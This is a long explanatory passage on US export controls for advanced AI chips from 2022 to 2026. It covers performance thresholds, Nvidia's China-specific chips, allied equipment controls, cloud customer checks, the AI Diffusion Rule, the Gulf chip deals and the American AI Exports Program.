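Officials spent months arguing over a new limit. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and the other three departments involved rejected this, a former official told The Wire China anonymously. This single account suggests that the government had not agreed on how much performance to allow.

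The new rule dropped link speed from the test. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, it added a "performance density threshold" to head off future workarounds. BIS defines the measure as

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. BIS counts only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors, which excludes older and less efficient designs. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it met either of these conditions:

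- TPP of 4,800 or more;
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more.

The density condition stops a seller from evading the TPP limit by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia divided an H100 into four equal pieces and sold them separately. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy four to get the original performance. But each piece would have a quarter of the original area, so its density would still be 19.4, more than three times the density limit. Nvidia would have to divide the chip into ten pieces to get each one's TPP below 1,600, and customers would have ten times as many chips to connect.

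BIS also created a lower tier for chips just under these limits. A seller could send one to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The tier covered data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Weaker chips needed neither a licence nor a notice.

The table shows the results of both tests for five chips, based on Nvidia's specifications. Link speed is the rate of each chip's main connection to other chips. Including each chip's slower connection to its host computer wouldn't change any of the results.

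| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Licence for China under October 2022 test | Licence for China under October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
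| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | No | No |

The A800 and H800 now needed a licence because their TPP was above 4,800, regardless of the speed of their links. Nvidia took the opposite approach with its next chip for China, the H20, which has the full-speed links of the H100 and a die of the same size, but only 15% of its TPP. The H20's TPP was 32 points below 2,400 and its density was a little below 3.2, which kept it out of the lower tier as well.

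Nvidia could hardly have made a single-die chip more powerful than the H20 without having to notify BIS. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would have needed a density below 1.6, and therefore a die of more than 1,500 square millimetres, nearly twice the size of the H20's. Nvidia's largest dies were already close to the biggest that chip factories can make. Its two smaller chips for China were also just under a limit, the L20 with a density of about 3.1 and the L2 with a TPP of about 1,540.

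The new test limited chips much more tightly than the old one. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's best chip of 2025 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip it could have sold to China under the 2022 test, and 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. But these ratios don't account for memory, because TPP doesn't measure it. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and moves data to and from it faster. This helps when a developer runs a finished model, whereas BIS had focused on chips for training.

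BIS had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, so the 2023 rule introduced the licence requirement based on where a buyer is headquartered. The rule also required licences for exports to many other countries, including the Gulf states. BIS would presume approval for most buyers in those countries, so the main effect was to give it a record of who was buying. BIS also asked cloud providers and others how it should deal with customers who rent chips.

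### Complying with the rule but not its aim

Nvidia followed the law throughout. Under the 2022 rule, it had to consider only whether the A800 met both conditions, not whether the chip would help a Chinese developer train a frontier model. In a statement to Tom's Hardware for *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'* (2023), the company said it was following the government's "clear guidelines" and working to offer compliant products to customers worldwide.

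Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to keep selling to China, which accounted for 21% of its revenue in 2022. By 2024 the share had fallen to 13%, according to The Wire China, although sales there had almost tripled. Those figures imply that total revenue grew nearly fivefold, so the falling share reflects demand elsewhere more than revenue lost to the controls. Nvidia also disputed the premise of the controls. A spokesperson told the magazine that commercial chip sales were no more of a security threat than sales of airliners or pickup trucks.

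Raimondo responded at a defence conference in California on 2 December 2023. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day". She acknowledged that some chip executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" about losing revenue, and told them, "Such is life." *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin 2023) reported that Nvidia had already designed three more chips for China by then. TweakTown reported that Nvidia had planned to launch the H20 on 16 November, about a month after BIS announced the new test, but had delayed the launch.

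Fierce Sensors reported in *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* that Raimondo wanted companies to work towards the government's goal, not just stay within its numerical limits. A fair reply is that companies need a published limit to know what they can sell, and BIS itself said it didn't want to interfere unduly with commercial trade. If a chip just under the limit is too dangerous to sell, the limit is too high. Nvidia would also have risked losing the market to competitors by holding back chips that the law allowed.

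But chip designers know their products better than officials do, and can redesign them faster than BIS can rewrite a rule. The government took a year to deal with the A800 and H800. In December 2023 Raimondo promised to act on redesigned chips the next day, but the government didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. She said BIS had a budget of only $200 million, about the cost of "a few fighter jets", and asked Congress for more.

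Money might not have been enough, because BIS also needed technical advice from the industry it regulated. One commenter on the 2022 rule wrote that the government didn't fully understand commercial supply chains and technologies. BIS replied in the Federal Register that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, which bring in industry experts, and had since worked with them extensively to revise the chip limits. Companies that stood to gain from looser limits were therefore well placed to influence them.

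Nvidia may have made poor use of that opportunity. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that the company had "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more say over where the line went if it had taken a different approach. The three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, also complained about the controls, but they cooperated enough to persuade many officials that narrow, targeted rules would work, according to a person familiar with the talks. They kept doing a lot of business in China, and the same person thought the government's choice of narrow rules "may actually have been a mistake". Cooperation can therefore be a form of lobbying, and a more cooperative company doesn't necessarily do more for the government's aims.

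### Why the controls needed the Netherlands and Japan

A ban on selling advanced chips to China has limited effect if China can buy the machines to make its own. American companies sell many of those machines, but ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. It also leads the market for the previous generation. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies make equipment for coating, etching and cleaning the silicon. If Washington restricted only American toolmakers, they would lose sales, while Chinese factories could limit their own losses by buying more from these foreign competitors.

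The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The Biden administration wanted broader limits and spent months in 2022 negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan. Because both were reluctant, it decided to act alone. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, called the October rule a "down payment" to show the allies that the United States was willing to bear costs too.

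Talks then sped up. Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington in January 2023, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow the American lead. The governments didn't publish the agreement, but each then changed its own rules:

- Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export-control list in July 2023. Its companies needed individual licences to send them to China and most other countries, but not to about 40 friendly ones.
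- The Netherlands began requiring licences in September 2023 for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the generation below its best. It extended the requirement to two older models a year later.

Neither country's rules named China, and both remained looser than the American ones. The three governments disagreed over which Chinese companies and which machines to restrict, and over whether their citizens could service equipment already in China. These machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing could have affected factories that had bought everything they needed years before.

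The United States had a good deal of influence over its allies, but it couldn't dictate their policies. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan's main motive was to stop China from developing AI for military use. He also called China "the golden market" and said that the Japanese government could accept the lost profits but "cannot accept conflict with the United States". Raimondo, who took over much of the diplomacy, was willing to threaten allies to get them to do more, according to a person familiar with the negotiations. Yet when BIS extended its control in December 2024 to advanced chipmaking equipment from anywhere in the world, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, leaving both to apply their own rules.

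## 2024 to January 2025: cloud companies as gatekeepers for other countries

A developer in Shanghai that couldn't import an H100 could still rent one in Virginia or Tokyo, because remote access needed no export licence. A buyer could also evade the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned data centres abroad by hiding its ownership behind a shell company.

According to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025), US officials worried about both practices, which was one reason they had extended licence requirements to countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. But an official who approves a licence sees only the planned sale, while the company that runs the data centre can see who its customers are and close their accounts. During 2024 the Biden administration tried to make more use of the companies' position.

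### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) compared this with the "know your customer" checks that other industries already make. The idea came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. That order addressed hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can identify them. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also addressed the risk that foreign customers might rent enough compute to train models that help with hacking.

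Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a provider would have had to:

- verify the identity of its foreign customers, and make sure that foreign resellers of its services did the same;
- tell the department when a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious hacking.

The department could also have restricted accounts from a particular country or person after an investigation linked them to hacking. But an ordinary Chinese company could still have rented as many chips as it liked if it gave its name. The proposal would have given the government information about remote access but little power to stop it.

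Cloud providers had been collecting very little of this information. Companies that answered an earlier request for comments reported no standard practice beyond asking for an email address and a means of payment. Most who commented on costs expected new checks to be a burden. Some thought capable hackers would evade the checks, and others thought foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The department offered exemptions to providers with good programmes against abuse.

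The proposal stalled and had still not been enacted in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. By then Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which the reports about model training depended on. In November 2026, BIS used a different method to address Chinese customers' remote access.

### What G42 gave up for Nvidia chips

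G42, the UAE's leading AI company, wanted large numbers of Nvidia chips, and from late 2023 any it bought needed a US licence. It also had Huawei equipment and investments in Chinese companies. Winter-Levy reports that after months of negotiation G42 sold its Chinese holdings, removed the Huawei technology and partnered with Microsoft. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

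Microsoft also signed a national-security agreement with the US government that allowed it to provide AI technology to G42, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Few of the terms are public. Officials later used the agreement as a model for draft rules that would require cloud companies to report key information to Washington and block Chinese access to chips, so Microsoft's commitments were probably similar.

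The US government gained a lot from the deal without spending anything. G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, cut its ties with Chinese suppliers and adopted American security practices, and an American company would supervise the chips. Microsoft gained a large customer and a partner in emerging markets, where Chinese providers might otherwise have become established first. Like the later H20 deal, this one depended on the licence requirement. Without it, G42 would have had much less reason to give up Huawei.

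The arrangement also showed how slow such bargaining is. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, interviewed companies and officials in several countries in late 2024. Microsoft was dismayed at the wait for licences, which continued even after G42 had reportedly met the American demands. Emirati sources said the Chinese government cited the delays as evidence that the United States was arrogant and unreliable. American officials also tried and failed to reach a wider agreement with the UAE government, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*.

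Some influential Republicans in Congress objected to putting such data centres in the UAE at all. A host state has physical access to the building, which makes it easier to steal a model or, in an extreme case, to seize the chips. The Carnegie Endowment cites the precedent of Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 to take sensitive information. Microsoft's supervision reduces the risk of theft by a customer or an employee, but could do little to stop a government from seizing the building.

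### Approval in advance

BIS couldn't negotiate a separate agreement like G42's for every data centre, so in September 2024 it opened an older programme, for validated end users, to data centres. Under this programme, BIS approves foreign or multinational buyers in advance, and exporters can then ship them controlled items without applying for a licence each time. Data centres that applied had to give BIS information about their customers, business activities, cybersecurity and limits on access.

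In October Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which dealt mainly with model developers. In it, he made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority and told agencies to warn developers about threats to their technology. He also asked the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models before their release, though developers could refuse without legal penalty. Three months later BIS gave cloud companies a much stronger reason to cooperate by making their expansion into most of the world depend on it.

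### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of its requirements. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The government never enforced the rule, but no US government has published a more detailed plan for controlling the spread of AI through cloud companies.

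The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text.

Eighteen close allies and partners could keep buying without limit: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The exemption covered only buyers that were also headquartered in the group, so an Emirati company's data centre in France would have needed a licence.

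Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, and the Chinese territory of Macau still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country fell into a middle group, where BIS would presume approval until the country reached a national cap and refuse applications after that.

The cap was 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap in chips was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents.

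The same cap applied to each country, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). India had the same cap as Switzerland, despite having about 160 times as many people. Chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, didn't count toward the cap. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States to align its policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy (White House, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

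The three-year cap of 50,000 H100s would have been enough for a very large data centre in early 2025, but it was less than 2% of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of that year.

### How many chips a middle-group country could get

BIS also created two kinds of approval for data-centre companies, and chips sent to an approved company didn't count against the host country's cap.

A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a universal validated end user. It could then build data centres in most of the world, within limits based on its total AI compute:

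- no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies;
- no more than 7% in any one middle-group country;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

A company from a middle-group country, such as G42, could become a national validated end user, but it needed separate approval for each country where it operated. Its limit in each country rose from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100-equivalents) in early 2025 to about 5.06 billion (320,000) in 2027. One part of the rule made approval conditional on an agreement between the two governments, but another provided only that officials might seek one.

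Poland, for example, was in the middle group, and its national cap allowed it up to 50,000 H100-equivalents. If an approved American cloud company owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s worldwide, it could install up to 7% of them, or 140,000, in Poland. The two routes together would let the country host up to 190,000. The table shows each route.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in the rule | H100-equivalents | Counts against national cap? |
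|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
| Licensed sales | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Licensed sales after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Approved middle-group company | 5.06 billion TPP by 2027 | 320,000 per company | No |
| Approved American cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents | 7% of its AI compute | 140,000 | No |

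The company could put at most 500,000 of its chips in the middle group of countries as a whole. If it gave three of them the maximum of 140,000 each, it would have only 80,000 left for the rest of the group. It would also have to keep at least 1 million in the United States.

The fleet of 2 million is an assumption, but the Biden administration seems to have had a larger one in mind. The White House said that 7% would likely come to "hundreds of thousands of chips" around the world, and even 200,000 chips would be 7% of a fleet of nearly 2.9 million. A company with only about 714,000 H100-equivalents could match a country's entire cap with 7% of its fleet.

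The 7% allowance would also grow with the company, while the national cap stayed fixed until the end of 2027. If the company's fleet grew as fast as the world's AI compute, by a factor of about 3.3 a year, its allowance in Poland would pass 450,000 after one year. Middle-group countries could therefore have hosted a great deal of compute, but an increasing share of it would have belonged to American companies, which Washington could order to stop serving them.

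### What the gatekeepers had to do

Approved companies had to accept many of the terms that G42 had accepted, along with some new ones. They had to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard that US agencies use for cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this each year. Server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The companies also had to account for their advanced chips twice a year and let BIS inspect their records and sites.

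National validated end users had to give BIS a list of their customers and show that their chips hadn't left the country, for example by measuring how quickly the chips responded to signals from nearby servers. BIS didn't ask the large American cloud companies for regular customer lists, so it would have known where their chips were but would usually have had to rely on the companies to know who was using them.

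In return, the large cloud companies would get faster decisions. BIS planned to decide on a complete application for universal status within 30 days, whereas Microsoft had waited months for licences for a single partner. BIS also promised not to add conditions beyond the published ones.

### The control on model weights

BIS also proposed, for the first time, to require licenses for exporting model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. Otherwise, a country with a capped number of chips might obtain a finished frontier model without paying to train one. The control covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any existing model had used, Winter-Levy reports. By default, BIS would deny licenses to anyone headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies. The control could also apply to a foreign-trained model if its developer had used American-controlled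 chips.

Open-weight models were exempt, because a licence can't restrict something that anyone can download. The threshold for closed models was also due to rise as open ones improved. If a published model matched the performance of closed models trained with, say, 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, closed weights below that level would no longer need a licence. The control would have weakened each time a Chinese developer published a better model.

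The rule also partly restricted renting chips. An approved cloud company couldn't train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the United States and the allies, but it could still rent out chips for running finished models or training smaller ones. Every model then in existence was smaller, so a Chinese developer could still have rented enough American compute to match the largest. The White House presented the rule's limited scope as deliberate, saying it wanted to stop countries of concern from training advanced systems without affecting ordinary uses, "from telecommunications to banking".

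### The case for the rule

The model developer Anthropic supported the rule more strongly than any other prominent American AI company. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department that April, Anthropic argued that smugglers would always evade controls aimed at individual countries by setting up shell companies wherever buyers need no licence. It said only a worldwide licence requirement would catch them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy similarly note that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the government tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and that controls on Southeast Asia might move it to India or Latin America.

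Anthropic's examples of smuggling vary in quality. It cited an alleged $390 million scheme in Singapore involving servers with Nvidia chips, which would be a serious breach. It also cited a network that sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million or about $226 each, to China through South Korea. By Anthropic's own figures an H100 cost over $23,000, so the Korean case can't have involved many of the chips the rule was meant to control.

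The company also wanted AI data centres built in the United States. It said that chips and electrical equipment were scarce, so a data centre in the Gulf would take the place of one at home, and that American developers could depend on foreign data centres in three to five years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy worried more about electricity. They expected the United States to struggle to supply enough power for the industry's plans, in which case data centres in Canada, Norway or Australia would add to the compute that American companies could use. The rule suited both views fairly well, because it left close allies unrestricted and limited only the middle group.

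Anthropic cited figures from Epoch AI as evidence that the existing controls worked. Since late 2021, American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold each year, and Chinese developers about threefold. If those rates continued, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow by a factor of 4.6 in three years. But the existing controls denied chips to China itself, so the figures are weak evidence of whether limits on Poland or India would slow China further. That depends on how many chips were reaching China through such countries. Anthropic buys compute and competes with Chinese developers but doesn't sell chips, so it would lose less from the caps than Nvidia would, and it might gain if they left more chips for American buyers.

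Winter-Levy defended the rule mainly as a replacement for negotiating country by country. It gave companies published terms instead of months of uncertainty, and gave other governments a reason to adopt American security standards. The rule had bipartisan support. The House committee on competition with China urged the administration to proceed, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the approach in an article with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

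### The case against it

Before the rule came out, five trade associations, including those of the chip and software industries, warned the White House that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East would see the caps as an attempt to hold them back and would turn to Chinese suppliers (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). Oracle called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry".

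Biden officials had considered this risk for about a year, and they replied that China had few advanced chips to sell. Huawei didn't appear to have equipped a single data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, Winter-Levy reports, and Chinese companies were still smuggling in American ones for their own use. Somala and Bye's later estimate that Huawei produced only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia supports the officials' argument. The argument was sound for the three years of the caps, but it would weaken as Chinese production grew, and the caps would encourage other countries to help that production grow.

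It also addresses only chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that middle-group countries might drift away from American control without an open break. Open-weight models, which the rule exempted, would have been an obvious way to do this, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were publishing good ones. A country could have used its 50,000 permitted American chips to run Chinese models.

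The associations' practical objections had mixed success. They said that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of competitors, to know whether a country had reached its cap. In the final version, BIS took on that job and planned to publish running totals, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The associations also complained that officials hadn't properly consulted them. The White House said it had talked to industry, Congress and foreign governments for ten months, and BIS allowed 120 days for comments before most companies had to comply. The associations also doubted that BIS had enough staff to run a worldwide licensing system, which was harder to answer. Anthropic, which supported the rule, also asked for BIS to have more money for enforcement.

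Even supporters of the rule recognised that small orders were a weak point. A buyer in a middle-group country could order 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Thirty such buyers could acquire 51,000 in a year, more than the national cap. The rule counted companies with the same ultimate owner as one buyer, but smugglers use shell companies to hide the owner. Anthropic asked for a lower limit, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested about 300 chips, doubling each year for three years.

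The diplomatic objection may have been the strongest. The middle group included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and Portugal, as well as Israel, India and Switzerland. India and Israel complained. One industry source told the Carnegie Endowment that country caps could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusted each government. The rule didn't mention any way for a country to move into the favoured group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep the basic structure but add Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole European Union to that group, raise India's cap and give other countries a way to move up. They also wanted to drop the 7% limit, because they thought it added little security beyond the 25% limit and the other safeguards.

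Companies reacted to the rule differently depending on what they sold. Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips to middle-group buyers, said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Mobile World Live's *US toughens up rules on AI chip exports* reported that Microsoft was "confident" it could comply. Microsoft already had a similar arrangement in the UAE, and a large cloud company could expect to gain customers who couldn't buy enough chips themselves under the caps. But Microsoft also had customers in countries that resented the caps, and in February 2025 Smith urged the Trump administration to loosen them.

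Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that the alternative, negotiating separate deals with dozens of governments, would overwhelm officials. The Trump administration nevertheless withdrew the rule and began with large deals in the Gulf. It continued to favour American operators. When BIS added licence requirements for five countries in November 2026, it exempted qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

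## 2025 and 2026: access for partner countries by negotiated deal

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day, and by the end of the week his administration had announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

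Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment had wanted to keep the country tiers and had also suggested "using chips as leverage to cut smart deals" with swing states. The administration dropped the tiers but pursued the deals. Poland and India could again buy chips without a licence, but the Gulf states still needed one under the 2023 rule, so Washington could offer them licences in negotiations.

The aim of the policy changed too. The Diffusion Rule had tried to limit how much advanced compute most countries could hold. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, models, software and applications to willing allies, on the reasoning that countries the United States didn't supply would turn to its rivals. The plan kept export controls, and Chavez (2025) points out in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's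 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that it also called for robust enforcement. But the government now counted a large foreign sale as a success for the policy, a position much closer to what Nvidia and Oracle had wanted.

### What the Gulf agreements promised

The preliminary agreement with the UAE reportedly allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, according to Chavez. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would install the other 400,000 in data centres in the UAE.

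A Blackwell GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s by Epoch AI's method, so 500,000 of them a year would equal about 1.25 million H100s. That is roughly a tenth of Nvidia's worldwide shipments at their late-2025 pace. G42's share alone would be 250,000 H100-equivalents a year. The Diffusion Rule would have limited an approved company from a middle-group country to 320,000 H100-equivalents in any one country by 2027. G42 would pass that limit in its second year.

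The main project is Stargate UAE, a planned ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 owns and pays for it, while OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies plan to supply and run the models and cloud services. Chavez calls such arrangements a "hybrid" form of sovereignty, because the host owns the buildings and American companies control much of what happens inside them.

Saudi Arabia's agreements divide control differently. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, is investing more than $5 billion jointly with Amazon Web Services in an "AI Zone" where Amazon will run the cloud. Humain is also buying Nvidia chips for separate data centres that it plans to own and operate. In November 2026, Qatar reached a deal similar to the Emirati one, with two-thirds of the chips reserved for data centres run by American companies. The table compares the projects, using Chavez's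 account of the situation in October 2025 and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

| Project | Chips announced | Who runs the computing | Security terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | About 100,000 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US companies | General commitments under a partnership between the governments; details still under negotiation |
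| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs models | None specific to the project |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia, first phase | 18,000 | Humain | None specific to the project |
| Qatar, through 2028 | Up to 300,000 | US companies for up to 200,000; the rest go to the state AI company, QAI | Physical and remote access, customer checks, monitoring by BIS |

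"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which official US documents have used in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order in autumn 2026.

### Fewer chips than the headlines

By October 2025, five months after the announcements, the government had disclosed no export licence for Stargate UAE or for Humain's first 18,000 chips. In November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That limit was nearly twice Humain's first order, but about a third of the annual number planned for G42 in the preliminary agreement.

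The announced sizes of the data centres can also mislead. A GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 100,000 chips planned for Stargate UAE's first phase would therefore use only about a fifth of its one gigawatt. Humain's 18,000 would use less than a tenth of a planned 500 megawatts. The hosts could use the remaining capacity only if Washington kept approving chips, which gives the US government influence for as long as they want to fill it.

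The security terms were also incomplete. Chavez expected the licences to forbid Chinese technology and personnel, and to require activity logs and American inspections. But Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the agreement between Microsoft and G42, which provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. The Humain projects relied on ordinary export controls, Saudi rules and the companies' own checks. The Commerce Department describes the conditions in its Qatar deal as "rigorous" and similar to those in its earlier Gulf deals, but it hasn't published the detailed terms.

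### What the Gulf states offered in return

The UAE pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. According to the White House, the UAE also agreed in May to build or finance American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion and later raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion. The U.S. Department of Commerce links Qatar's chips to an economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion", which includes direct investment.

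Qatar's total is more than five times the country's annual economic output and covers much besides AI, so these totals shouldn't be treated as a price paid for chips. The UAE's promise to match its own data centres with ones in the United States is more specific. It partly answers Anthropic's objection that a data centre in the Gulf takes the place of one in the United States, but Emirati money can't quickly increase the supply of chips or electrical transformers that data centres in both places need.

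### OpenAI's offer to governments

In May 2025 OpenAI also launched its own programme, OpenAI for Countries. It offered to help governments build data centres on their own territory and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and needs. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. OpenAI said it would coordinate the programme with the US government, whose permission it would need wherever the chips required a licence. The first project was Stargate UAE.

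The programme suits a government that wants its citizens' data to stay in the country. It is less helpful to one that wants sovereign AI, meaning AI it can keep using without another state's permission. OpenAI doesn't publish the trained parameters of its leading models, so the host country would have the building and perhaps the chips, but OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", although its first partner, the UAE, is a federation of hereditary monarchies. Chavez acknowledges that neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is a democracy but thinks the projects could carry democratic values if their design included transparency and accountability. There is little evidence yet that the projects do this. The parties haven't published the Microsoft–G42 agreement, and Chavez warns that without good oversight the projects could become American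 "in name only".

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government spent a year in intensive talks with the UAE before Trump's visit, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that advised the Commerce Department on its export plans. Officials couldn't repeat this with dozens of countries, so on 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, companies would assemble standard offers and the government would promote them.

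The companies apply in groups called consortia. Each offers a full-stack package, a joint offer with five layers:

- chips, servers, cloud services and related equipment;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- cybersecurity;
- applications for uses such as healthcare or government administration.

The programme's first call for proposals was due by October 2025 but did not open until 1 April 2026. By the deadline of 30 June, the Commerce Department had 78 applications, according to its International Trade Administration (2026). A department official said this was three times as many as the department had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials worried that they had too few staff for the work.

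On 16 November 2026 the department chose the first 33 packages. Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one of them. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, Salesforce's package runs AI agents on its own and other developers' models, using its cloud software on infrastructure in the United States. A company may join several consortia, and few companies make advanced AI chips, so many of the 33 packages probably depend on the same suppliers.

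### Conditions for joining

The lead company in each consortium must be American, but other members can be foreign. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) excludes members, subcontractors and local partners that are based in or controlled from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China.

The hardware normally satisfies the programme's test of American content if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This could be difficult for a package built around Nvidia chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of them. But a package that fails the test can still win approval if the commerce secretary decides that it serves the national interest.

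The rules for models depend on ownership instead. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. A foreign open-weight model can also qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, unless its developer is from a country of concern. A French open-weight model could therefore be part of a package, but Kimi K3 could not, because its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese.

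In exceptional cases the department can even let a foreign "national champion" provide most of the hardware or the model, though only in its own country. A government could then buy from the programme while still supporting a local AI company. This concession to sovereignty limits how far the programme can make American models the standard everywhere.

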